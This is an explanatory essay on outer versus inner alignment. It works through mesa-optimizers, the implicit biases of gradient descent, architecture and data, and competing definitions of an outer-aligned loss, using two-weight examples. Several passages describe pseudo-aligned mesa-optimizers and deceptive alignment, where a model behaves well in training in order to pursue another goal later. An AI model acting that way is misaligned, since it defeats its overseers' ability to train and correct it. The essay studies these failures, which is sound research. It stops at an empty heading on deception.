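# Implicit training objectives and the split between outer and inner alignment

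## What do outer and inner alignment mean?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers want. Present-day systems learn their behaviour through training, so researchers often divide the problem in two. *Outer alignment* is the match between the training objective and what the designers want. *Inner alignment* is the match between the goal a trained system pursues and the training objective. Designers may train a system towards the wrong thing, or train it towards the right thing and still end up with a system that pursues something else.

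The split between outer and inner alignment works only if there is a fact about what the training objective is. The obvious candidate is the formula the programmers wrote down. But training also favours some systems over others for reasons that aren't in any formula, the best known of which is probably a tendency towards simple solutions. People who use the two terms disagree about whether such reasons count as part of the objective.

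### How training picks a model

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. It computes an output from these parameters and an input, such as a sentence, a photograph, or the current view of a maze. The parameters start out more or less random, so the first outputs are useless, and training changes the parameters until the outputs are good.

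For this, the programmers need a number that measures how good the outputs are. If lower is better, the number is called a *loss*. For a network that labels photographs, the loss might measure how far its labels are from the correct ones, averaged over all the photographs. If higher is better, the number is called a *reward*. Programmers mostly use rewards when the network takes actions, as in a game, and they want it to collect as much reward as possible over time. For most of what follows, a reward can be treated as a loss with the sign flipped.

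The standard way to lower a loss is *gradient descent*. Write $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $L(\theta)$ for the loss that the network has with those parameters. At each step the procedure works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and then moves all of them a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

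Here $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of those rates of change and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. After enough steps the loss is low. Nobody picked the final parameters by hand, and it is hard to tell by looking at them what the network has learned.

The *training data* are the examples that the loss or reward covers during this process. The *deployment data* are the situations in which the finished model is used, and they always differ somewhat from the training data. A model *generalises* well if it keeps doing the right thing in situations that were not in its training data.

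Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a small example of how this can go wrong. An agent learns to find its way through mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in the training mazes all the doors happen to be red. One rule the agent might learn is "go to the door". Another is "go to the red thing". Over a thousand training mazes each rule collects a reward of exactly 1,000. Now put the agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. An agent with the door rule still collects its reward. An agent with the red rule steers skilfully to a red object and collects nothing. (The agent might also just get lost, but that is a less interesting failure.)

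Both rules earn the maximum reward on every training maze, so differences in reward cannot determine which one the model learns. Training still ends with one particular set of parameters, so something else must. Whatever makes training favour one model over another, apart from the data, is its *inductive bias*. It can come from the architecture (how the programmers lay out the network's computations), the random starting parameters, the details of the update steps, or penalties that the programmers add.

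Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, made the same point on the podcast AXRP using mazes that have a green arrow at the exit. If the designers later put the arrow somewhere in the middle, an agent that learned to reach the exit and one that learned to reach the arrow will head for different places, although no test on the training mazes could have told them apart. He argued that the inductive biases determine which of the two agents a designer gets.

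### Base and mesa-objectives

The 2019 paper covers the special case where the trained model itself has something like a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Most image classifiers are also products of a search but do no searching themselves.

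Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. The paper calls gradient descent, or any other learning algorithm used this way, the *base optimizer*, and calls the objective that guides its search the *base objective*. The resulting network might sometimes be an optimizer too. For example, it might consider several routes through a maze and pick the one that scores best by some standard of its own. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below rather than above), and its standard is the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the base optimizer found that led to good performance in training, and the programmers do not set it.

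"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as an illustration. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for genetic fitness, and it produced human brains, which make plans. But people do not plan for the spread of their genes; they care about food, company and comfort, and some decide not to have children. So evolution is a base optimizer with fitness as its base objective, and humans are mesa-optimizers with other objectives. The paper cautions that the analogy probably won't survive close scrutiny. It offers the analogy as an evocative way to explain the concepts, and only to some extent as proof that such a thing can happen.

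They also wrote down how the two levels fit together, on the assumption that the mesa-optimizer is perfectly good at pursuing its own objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

The right-hand formula describes the model. Given parameters $\theta$, it adopts the policy $\pi_\theta$ (a way of behaving) that does best by its mesa-objective. The left-hand formula describes training, which looks for the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. Training scores the policy, so the mesa-objective affects the score only through the policy it produces. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward counts only whether the lamp is lit. A model whose mesa-objective is to press the button and a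 model whose mesa-objective is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can, so they tie for first place, and the formula doesn't specify which one training selects.

The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective across a wide range of situations, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The agent that learned to go to red things is pseudo-aligned. Its designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, so on this account only inner alignment failed.

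How much of this applies to real systems depends on whether their networks search internally, which is hard to establish. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger guessed that most systems of the time did not. The strict inner alignment problem arises only for models that search. The puzzle about red doors is more general, because a model that has only habits must also do something when it meets blue doors instead.

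### What counts as the base objective?

Hubinger and colleagues first define the base objective as "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using to select between different possible systems". Their glossary is no more specific. There, a base objective is the objective of a base optimizer, and a base optimizer is an optimizer that searches through algorithms according to some objective.

On a narrow reading of the definition, the criterion is the loss or reward that the programmers chose. Much of the paper fits this reading. When the authors restate outer alignment for machine learning, they describe it as matching "the specified loss function" to the intended goal. They also write that practitioners directly control the base objective, since practitioners either specify the loss or train a model to supply it. In discussing the conditions that might produce mesa-optimizers, the authors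 group the base objective and the training data under "the task", and the learning algorithm, architecture and inductive biases under "the base optimizer".

The narrow reading of the base objective leaves out some of what the training code lowers. Programmers often add a penalty for large parameters to the loss, known as weight regularisation, and gradient descent lowers the sum of the two without distinguishing between them. Yet the paper describes weight regularisation as selection on a model's internal structure, separate from selection on how its policy performs on the base objective. Here, the *written objective* means everything in the code that training lowers, which is the loss plus any penalties.

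One can also read "whatever criterion" literally, so that the base objective includes everything that affects which model comes out, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The evolution example almost requires this reading, because evolution has no programmer and no specified loss, and fitness is just a name for what decides which organisms leave descendants. Elsewhere the paper comes close to the broad reading when it allows the base objective to be "simply some fitness function by which learned algorithms are being selected". The broad wording was still in use in 2023, when the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* defined the base objective as the rationale by which the base optimizer selects between models.

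A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the definition refers to a criterion the optimizer was *using*, and gradient descent does not use simplicity the way it uses the loss. It computes the loss at every step but may never compute anything about simplicity. This is a fair point about biases that come from the architecture, but it does not apply to the penalty on large parameters, which gradient descent does compute.

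The broad reading has its own difficulty. The base objective grades whole systems, while the mesa-objective grades a system's outputs. *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* argues that the two cannot agree because they are functions of different types. This seems manageable for the maze. Reaching a door is something that happens in a single maze, so the agent can have it as a goal, and training can score the agent by how often it does so across many mazes. Simplicity, however, is a property of the agent itself. An agent that goes to red things because that is the simpler rule does not thereby have simplicity as a goal. If simplicity is part of the base objective, then it is unclear what it would mean for the agent's goal to match that objective.

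### Where the paper puts simplicity

Hubinger and colleagues expected nearly every base optimizer to have a *simplicity bias*, meaning that training favours simple models. They named deliberate sources of this bias, such as penalties on the parameters or architectures that make different parts of a network share parameters, as well as unintended ones. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without any penalty, and a network of limited size has to compress what it learns to perform well.

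*Risks from Learned Optimization* first uses this bias to explain why mesa-optimizers might appear at all, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of specific behaviours. The bias is also a reason why a mesa-optimizer might have the wrong objective. Many more objectives merely fit the training data than match the base objective everywhere, so some of them are likely to be especially simple. The paper predicts that in most cases several pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizers will be less complex than any robustly aligned one. Humans show how this could work. For people to value genetic fitness itself, evolution would have had to build in a model of DNA, which nothing in an early human's experience could have supplied. Food and pain are much simpler to specify because the senses detect them directly.

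The paper also considers how hard it would be to train the simpler rivals away. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that training finds objectives more easily the fewer bits they take to write down. There are $2^n - 1$ strings shorter than $n$ bits, so a base objective of 20 bits could have up to about a million shorter rivals. For every rival that fits the training data, the designers need a situation where it conflicts with the base objective and the model loses reward by following it. One new maze may rule out many rivals at once, but the number to rule out still doubles with each extra bit in the base objective.

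Here, simplicity pulls the mesa-objective away from the base objective. On this narrow reading, simplicity must lie outside the base objective, and the failures it causes are inner alignment failures. But the same paper also discusses deceptive alignment, now usually called scheming, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal later on. There it considers a base optimizer that is "selecting based on description length". By the paper's own definition, anything a base optimizer selects by is part of its base objective, which in this case would include simplicity.

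Later usage has not settled the definitions. A commenter in the discussion *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?* assigns the loss and the environment to outer alignment, and the inductive biases, architecture and optimisation procedure to inner alignment. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a more recent essay by one of the 2019 authors, describes both problems without mentioning a base objective.

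If the agent learned to go to red things because that rule was the simpler of the two, its failure can be classed as either an inner or an outer alignment problem, depending on what counts as the base objective. If the base objective is the reward, the designers chose the right objective and the agent failed to adopt it, which is an inner problem. If the base objective is everything training selects for, the designers were training for a combination of reward and simplicity that they didn't want, which is an outer problem. The agent, the mazes and the parameters are the same in both descriptions.

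## What does training select for besides the loss?

In the mazes where every door was red, two rules earned the same reward, so something other than the reward determined which one the network learned. Identifying that factor in a real network is very hard, but the same thing happens in a model with only two parameters, where we can do all the calculations by hand.

### Two weights and one data point

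The model takes two numbers as input and multiplies each by a parameter, or *weight*. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The training data consist of one example, the input $(1, 2)$ with the correct output 5. The loss is the squared error:

$$L(w) = (w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$$

Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ bring the loss to zero. These solutions form a straight line that includes $(1, 2)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(5, 0)$. On the new input $(1, 0)$ the output is just $w_1$, so $(1, 2)$ predicts 1 and $(5, 0)$ predicts 5, although both fit the training example exactly.

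Gradient descent still has to end somewhere. The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla L(w) = 2\,(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\cdot(1, 2)$$

This vector always lies along $(1, 2)$, the training input, and the size of the error affects only its length. So if the weights start at $(0, 0)$, every step moves them along the line from the origin through $(1, 2)$. With a step size of 0.05, they go to $(0.5, 1)$, then $(0.75, 1.5)$, then $(0.875, 1.75)$, and the error halves each time. They converge to $(1, 2)$.

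This is also the smallest solution, if size means $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The sum is 5 for $(1, 2)$, 10 for $(3, 1)$ and 25 for $(5, 0)$. The direction $(1, 2)$ is at right angles to the line of solutions, so following it from the origin is the shortest way to reach the line. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent from the origin converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squares in any squared-error problem of this kind with too few data to fix the weights. From most other starting points, it reaches a different solution.

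No line of the training code computes $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. But a programmer could easily add one, using the weight regularisation described earlier:

$$L(w) + \lambda\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how much size matters. Setting the gradient of this sum to zero gives a single solution:

$$w = \frac{5}{5 + \lambda}\,(1, 2)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the weights are about $(0.83, 1.67)$, and the output on the training example is about 4.17, so the penalty makes the fit somewhat less accurate. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the weights are about $(0.998, 1.996)$. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, the weights approach $(1, 2)$.

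Training therefore reaches the same model, which predicts 1 on the input $(1, 0)$, with or without a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes weight size part of the written objective, but without it weight size is still an implicit objective, a quantity that training behaves as if it were minimising. If the right answer on $(1, 0)$ is 5, both versions are off by 4.

The two preferences aren't quite interchangeable, though. A penalty with a fixed $\lambda$ sacrifices some fit for smaller weights, while gradient descent from zero only selects among solutions that fit perfectly.

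Of the sources of inductive bias listed earlier, only a penalty appears in the code as a quantity to minimise. The optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters, and its settings), the architecture and the starting parameters shape the result in other ways, as do the training data.

### The optimiser

Unlike squared error, the losses used for classification often have no minimum that training can reach. Suppose a linear model sorts examples into two classes by the sign of its output, and some choice of weights gets every example right, which means the data are *linearly separable*. Let $m$ be the output on an example, with the sign flipped for the negative class, so that a positive $m$ is a correct answer. The usual loss, the logistic loss, is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. Once every example is classified correctly, doubling all the weights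 doubles every $m$ and lowers the loss without changing any classification. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction, which determines the boundary between the classes, can converge.

Soudry and colleagues proved that it settles on the *maximum-margin* classifier, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After $t$ steps the weights are

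$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example an $m$ of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The main idea of the proof is simple. An example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly like $e^{-m}$, so an example with $m = 20$ pulls about 22,000 times less than one with $m = 10$. The examples nearest the boundary end up doing almost all the steering.

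The theorem covers linear models, separable data, losses with this kind of exponential tail and step sizes below a certain bound. It holds for any starting point, because the weights grow until their initial values are negligible. For almost all datasets, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why it can help to keep training a classifier that already makes no mistakes on the training data.

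An explicit penalty leads to the same classifier here too. Rosset and colleagues showed in 2004 that if one adds a penalty on the squared weights to such a loss and shrinks the penalty towards zero, the solution tends to the maximum-margin one. A penalty of fixed size generally leads to a different solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, accordingly gives the maximum margin the same role in classification that the smallest solution has in problems like the two-weight one.

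There is some evidence beyond linear models. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on research method, Lyu and Li extended the theorem in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which scaling up all the parameters only scales up the output. They also found that the margins of networks trained on standard image datasets kept growing after the training error reached zero.

But the result depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues stress that switching to Adam, a popular method that adapts the step for each parameter, changes the bias. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, leads to the widest margin under a different measure of size, the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) makes the general point that when a loss has many minima, each optimisation algorithm can have its own bias. The same loss, data and model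 can therefore produce different classifiers under different optimisers.

Even the step size has an effect. Each step of gradient descent covers a finite distance in a straight line, whereas an idealised version, *gradient flow*, would correct its direction continuously. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a loss whose gradient flow passes close to the points where ordinary gradient descent lands. For a step size $h$ it is

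$$\widetilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{h}{4}\,\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2$$

In a time $h$, gradient flow on $L$ moves the parameters by $-h\nabla L + \frac{h^2}{2} H \nabla L$, plus smaller terms, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. A gradient descent step of size $h$ moves them by only $-h\nabla L$. Adding $\frac{h}{4}\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$ to the loss that gradient flow follows cancels the $\frac{h^2}{2} H \nabla L$ term, because it adds $\frac{h}{2} H \nabla L$ to the gradient. So gradient descent behaves roughly as if the loss included a penalty on steep places, and the penalty grows with the step size.

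The derivation assumes that each step uses all the training data and that the step size is moderate. Barrett and Dherin could not calculate in general how large a moderate step can be, though their experiments suggested that the moderate range overlaps substantially with the step sizes used in practice. In practice, each step usually uses only a small random batch of examples. For a single such step, *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives the same penalty, applied to the loss on that batch. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the method to Adam and a related optimiser.

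Unlike the penalty with $\lambda$, this one cannot rank models that fit the data perfectly. The loss gradient is zero wherever the loss is zero, so the penalty is zero for all of these models. It does change the path training takes, which may lead to a different solution.

In the two-weight model, the effect doesn't even change the path of training. The squared gradient is exactly $20L$, so the modified loss is $(1 + 5h)L$, which has the same downhill directions as $L$. Starting from $(0, 0)$, training reaches $(1, 2)$ with any step size small enough to converge. The effect does appear in a model Barrett and Dherin used, which has output $abx$ and parameters $a$ and $b$. Its solutions lie along a curve, and larger steps took training along a longer path to a solution with a smaller $a^2 + b^2$.

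Barrett and Dherin then trained five-layer networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, with between 50 and 1,600 units per layer and seven step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. Larger steps went with smaller gradients, a flatter loss around the solution and better accuracy on new digits. Because changing the step size might alter other things too, they checked the result by adding the penalty to the loss explicitly and training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose by more than 12%. This is good evidence that a penalty of this form helps, but weaker evidence about how much the implicit version contributes in ordinary training, because the explicit penalty was meant to be stronger than any usable step size could make it. They expected the implicit penalty to be one of several factors in large networks.

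Calling this penalty an extra preference is also odd. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a full-data step of gradient descent is identical to $-h\nabla L$, the update the programmers wrote. The penalty appears only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow, which nobody runs. Whether the penalty counts as unwritten therefore depends on what one takes plain training to be.

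### Architecture and starting weights

The architecture can change the outcome even when the loss, the data and the update rule stay the same. Suppose the two-weight model stores each weight as a square, $w_1 = u_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_2^2$, and training adjusts $u_1$ and $u_2$. The model can still represent $(1, 2)$. The gradient is zero when both $u$'s are exactly zero, so suppose they start at 0.01. Each update to a $u$ is proportional to both its current size and the matching input, so the $u$ with the larger input grows faster, and its larger size then speeds its growth further. With very small steps, training ends near $w = (0.016, 2.49)$ and the model predicts about 0.016 on the input $(1, 0)$, where the plain model predicted 1.

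A calculation like this is usually infeasible for larger networks, but one can draw parameters at random and record which function the network computes. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this 100 million times, without any training, for networks with ten layers of 40 units. Each network took seven bits as input and output 0 or 1, so there were 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions.

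The measure of simplicity was the *Lempel-Ziv complexity* of a function's 128 answers written as a string of zeros and ones, which is low for repetitive strings and high for strings without a pattern. The number of strings of complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so if every function were equally likely, nearly every draw would be complex. Instead, the probability of drawing any particular function fell roughly like $2^{-K}$, which offset the growth in the number of functions and spread the draws almost evenly across levels of complexity.

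A bias can exist without being the reason networks generalise. This study is stronger than most because the researchers could weaken the bias, which they did by raising the spread of the random starting weights, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8. At $\sigma_w = 8$ the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that the random networks mostly produced those.

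They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the correct function was simple, the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ did much better than those with $\sigma_w = 8$, and they typically learned something even simpler than the correct function. When the correct function was very complex, both did badly.

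The researchers also roughly predicted the mix of functions that trained networks learned, without training any networks. They multiplied the probability that a random network computes a function of a given complexity by a term for how well functions of that complexity fit the data. For these networks, architecture and starting weights explain most of the preference for simple functions, and the optimiser does little more than find a function that fits.

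This result can't be extended directly to the largest models. For images, Mingard and colleagues used a different measure of complexity (roughly, how densely the boundaries between classes are packed). Starting weights with a wider spread again went with more complex functions and worse accuracy, but the networks were too big to repeat the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

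In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where the preference for simple functions does harm. They measured complexity by *total variation*, which is how much the network's output moves up and down, on average, as the input moves in a straight line from one training example to another. They changed the bias by changing the *activation function*, the small fixed function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They used an outer training loop to design the activation function, scoring each candidate by how well networks trained from scratch with it generalised.

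For classifying images the search produced almost no improvement. When it started from ReLU, it ended at something very close to another common choice, GeLU. The usual networks seem to suit images well, perhaps because researchers spent years tuning them on images. Elsewhere there were clear gains:

- When networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the designed activations gave better accuracy, and the more accurate networks were the more complex ones.
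- On 16 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method. Designed activations closed the gap, although the best level of complexity varied between datasets.
- On 22 small arithmetic-like tasks, a single activation function designed for all of them reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU.

One of their experiments closely resembles the red doors. Each training image was a collage of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, and either part was enough to give the correct label. The researchers then tested the networks on collages in which only one part carried the label. ReLU networks had learned to use only the digit, the simpler cue, and did no better than chance (10%) when they had to rely on the photograph. Changing the activation function shifted the networks towards one cue or the other, with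 the same training images and the same loss. With enough training, however, even the networks designed to favour the photographs came to rely mainly on the digits.

Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias comes from the architecture and isn't an inevitable product of gradient descent. Their experiments used small, simple networks, so they better support the claim that architecture can control the bias than the claim that it accounts for all of the bias in large models.

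Studies also define "simple" differently. Mingard and colleagues measured how far a table of answers compresses, and Teney and colleagues measured how much an output fluctuates. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure based on frequencies. All three measures describe the function that a network computes, not how simple a goal is, which the 2019 argument about mesa-objectives depends on.

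### The data

Inductive bias, as defined earlier, leaves out the effect of the data. In the simplest case, the data determine a single solution, so no inductive bias is needed to choose one. For example, adding a second training example to the two-weight problem, with input $(1, 0)$ and answer 5, would leave $(5, 0)$ as the only solution.

But data also affect what a given bias favours. Suppose we record the second input in units ten times smaller, so that the training example becomes $(1, 20)$, still with the answer 5. Gradient descent from zero again finds the smallest solution, which is now about $(0.012, 0.249)$. On the input $(1, 0)$ this model predicts about 0.012 instead of 1, even though the change of units added no information and ruled out no solution.

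The amount of data matters as well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models such as neural networks. It concerns Bayesian inference, in which one weighs all possible parameters by how well they explain the data. For a solution with average loss $\ell$ per example and complexity $c$, the theory gives a score of approximately

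$$n\ell + c \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, and the lower score wins. The complexity $c$ is a measure of flatness: it is low when one can change the parameters in many ways without raising the loss much.

In an invented example, a simple solution has $\ell = 0.02$ and $c = 5$, and a more accurate one has $\ell = 0.01$ and $c = 15$. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 55 and the accurate one about 114, so the simple one is favored for its lower score although its loss is twice as high. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 2,058 and 1,173, and the accurate one is favored. The scores are equal at around 9,100 examples.

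In this account, as with a penalty of fixed size, a simpler solution can win even if it fits the data worse. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that this could happen with human values, which are complicated. Even if the training data fully specify the behaviour that the designers want, a simpler and less well-aligned solution might win as long as the data are limited.

The theorem is about Bayesian inference, which is a different procedure from gradient descent, so how far the worry applies is an empirical question. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one encouraging parallel, an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. During training, these networks first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then moved on to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. The theory would predict this order if more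 training steps act like more data.

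## If many models minimise the loss, when is the loss outer aligned?

A loss gives every model a number, while designers want a certain kind of behaviour, so it isn't obvious what it means for the two to match. One approach is to ask whether the designers would be happy with the models that have the best possible loss. Hubinger (2020) does this in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, defining an objective as outer aligned if all the models that perform optimally on it, after perfect training on infinite data, are aligned with what people intend.

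Both "all" and "infinite data" matter here, because many models can tie for the best loss. Let $M$ be the set of models that reach the lowest possible loss and $A$ the set of aligned models. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model that training ends with, and assume for now that training does minimise the loss, so $\hat\theta$ is in $M$. Someone who calls a loss outer aligned could mean any of three conditions:

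- *Every* minimiser is aligned: $M \subseteq A$.
- *Some* minimiser is aligned: $M \cap A \neq \varnothing$.
- The *selected* minimiser is aligned: $\hat\theta \in A$.

The every condition implies the selected condition, which implies the some condition. Neither implication works in reverse, as the two-weight model shows.

### The three conditions on two weights

The model's only training example was the input $(1, 2)$ with the answer 5, and every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ had zero loss. Suppose the designers also want the answer 5 on the input $(1, 0)$, which isn't in the training data. Then the only aligned model has weights $(5, 0)$. It has zero loss, so the "some" condition holds. But the models with weights $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$ also have zero loss, so the "every" condition fails.

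Whether the selected condition holds depends on the starting weights. From $(0, 0)$, gradient descent ends at $(1, 2)$, which gives 1 on the new input. From $(4, -2)$ the initial error is the same, so gradient descent takes the same steps and ends at $(4, -2) + (1, 2) = (5, 0)$, the aligned model. The table adds three variations, and in all of them the designers want 5 on the input $(1, 2)$.

| Training data | Wanted on $(1, 0)$ | Start | Trained weights | Every | Some | Selected |
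|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,2) \to 5$ | 5 | $(0,0)$ | $(1,2)$ | no | yes | no |
| $(1,2) \to 5$ | 5 | $(4,-2)$ | $(5,0)$ | no | yes | yes |
| $(1,2) \to 5$ | 1 | $(0,0)$ | $(1,2)$ | no | yes | yes |
| $(1,2) \to 5$ and $(1,0) \to 5$ | 5 | any | $(5,0)$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $(1,2) \to 7$ (a wrong label) | 5 | $(0,0)$ | $(1.4, 2.8)$ | no | no | no |

The "some" condition fails only when the label is wrong. It is too weak to be a useful definition, because a loss that is zero for all models would satisfy it as long as any aligned model exists. The "every" condition is too strong. In the third row, training from zero reliably gives the right answer on both inputs, but the condition still fails because of models that this training never produces.

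### Finite data

With finite data and a flexible model, the condition that every model in $M$ is aligned almost never holds. If an aligned model fits the data perfectly, we can change only its answer on one input that will come up in deployment but isn't in the training set, and make that answer harmful. The altered model has the same loss, so it is also in $M$, but it isn't aligned.

This argument needs a class of models large enough to contain the altered one. The two-weight class is too small, which is why a second example settles everything in the fourth row. The networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, with 128 possible inputs, are a better guide. A vast number of functions fit their training set, and only one of them is right on every other input. Even if the training set lacked just one input, two functions would fit it. A language model has vastly more possible inputs than any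 training set contains.

The argument also assumes that the loss depends only on the model's outputs. If the written objective includes a penalty on large weights, the two-weight model has a single minimiser and the three conditions become equivalent. With a small penalty, that minimiser gives almost 1 on $(1, 0)$, which is nearly right if the designers want 1 and badly wrong if they want 5, so someone still has to check whether the penalty selects the right model.

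On separable data, no model minimises the logistic loss, because larger weights can always lower it further. $M$ is then empty, so the condition that every model in $M$ is aligned holds trivially. One could avoid this by defining $M$ as the models whose loss is close to the infimum, which is all that real training achieves.

### Infinite data

If the training data cover all inputs and give the right answers, only $(5, 0)$ has zero loss in the two-weight model, so all three conditions hold whatever the starting weights.

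To narrow down the models that minimise the loss, the data must include situations where those models give different outputs. Infinitely many examples of the form $(2, 4) \to 10$, $(3, 6) \to 15$ and so on all impose the same condition, $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, so every model on that line still fits them. Hubinger therefore explains in a footnote to his post that "infinite data" means optimal loss on all the data points the model ever encounters, and he confirmed in the comments that this includes deployment.

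Hubinger required optimal answers only on the inputs the model actually receives, not on every input it *could* encounter. A commenter objected that a model can then always get a perfect score by memorising a finite list of answers, which doesn't seem like alignment. Either memorisers count as misaligned, in which case no objective is outer aligned, or they count as aligned only because they never receive an input that isn't on the list. Hubinger's other definitions suggest that they count as aligned, since he calls an agent aligned if it doesn't take actions that people would judge to be bad.

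For models that take actions, he asked for the best policy in the environment the model actually experiences. He conceded that a reward may not have a clear value across the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down where it doesn't. For instance, a reward of 1 for reaching a door is clear enough in any maze, but less so in a city.

The definition works well for objectives that are wrong in principle. Hubinger's example is training a model to maximise paperclips, which is an outer failure because no amount of data would make the best paperclip maximiser a good thing to have. The definition does not depend on architecture, so this objective is still an outer failure if engineers use a different kind of network.

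For the same reason, we can't learn anything about a particular training run from the definition. Squared error with correct answers is outer aligned by this standard whether the run starts at $(0, 0)$ and the finished model is off by 4 on the new input, or starts at $(4, -2)$ and the model is right. Hubinger classifies the difference between such runs under *objective robustness*, which means that the goal a model appears to pursue agrees with the base objective. Inner alignment is the special case where the model is a mesa-optimizer. So all the effects of inductive bias fall on the inner side of the split, if "inner" is used broadly to cover objective robustness.

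*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* applies the definition to an ideal predictor that starts from the *universal prior*, which gives every computer program a weight that shrinks with the program's length. Some short programs might contain agents who predict accurately until a false prediction serves their purposes. The paper argues that this is a problem of inner alignment, not outer alignment. That seems right given the definition, because a prior only affects the choice among programs that fit the data so far, and the definition considers models after all the data are in.

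Perfect training is a strong assumption. Suppose the loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, averaged over all inputs. A model that does something terrible on one input in a million and answers the rest correctly has a loss of only 0.000001. If real training only gets close to the minimum, it can still produce a misaligned model, however much data there is.

### The model that training selects

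The selected condition avoids these idealisations because it concerns the model that training actually produces. But if a loss is outer aligned exactly when that model is aligned, then every misaligned model comes from an outer misaligned loss, which leaves nothing for inner alignment to explain.

The selected condition isn't really about the loss either. It fails in the first row of the table and holds in the second, though both rows have the same loss, data and architecture. A programmer who took the first row for an outer failure and looked for a mistake in the loss wouldn't find one, because 5 is the correct answer.

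*Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), an essay that compares several ways of drawing the distinction, suggests as a compromise calling failures outer if they are caused mainly by wrong training rewards and inner if they are caused mainly by inductive biases. Because both factors contribute to everything a model does, the essay proposes asking how much the designers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the failure. If a few easy corrections would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer.

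In the first row of the table, the result of this test depends on whether the designers may only relabel the existing example or may also add one. If they may only relabel it, they can get the right answer on $(1, 0)$ by changing the label from 5 to 25. But training then ends at $(5, 10)$, which wrongly gives 25 on $(1, 2)$, where the model was previously right. If they may add an example, adding $(1, 0) \to 5$ fixes everything. So the failure is either easy or impossible to correct, depending on whether the choice of training inputs is part of the objective.

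### Wentworth and Hubinger on deception

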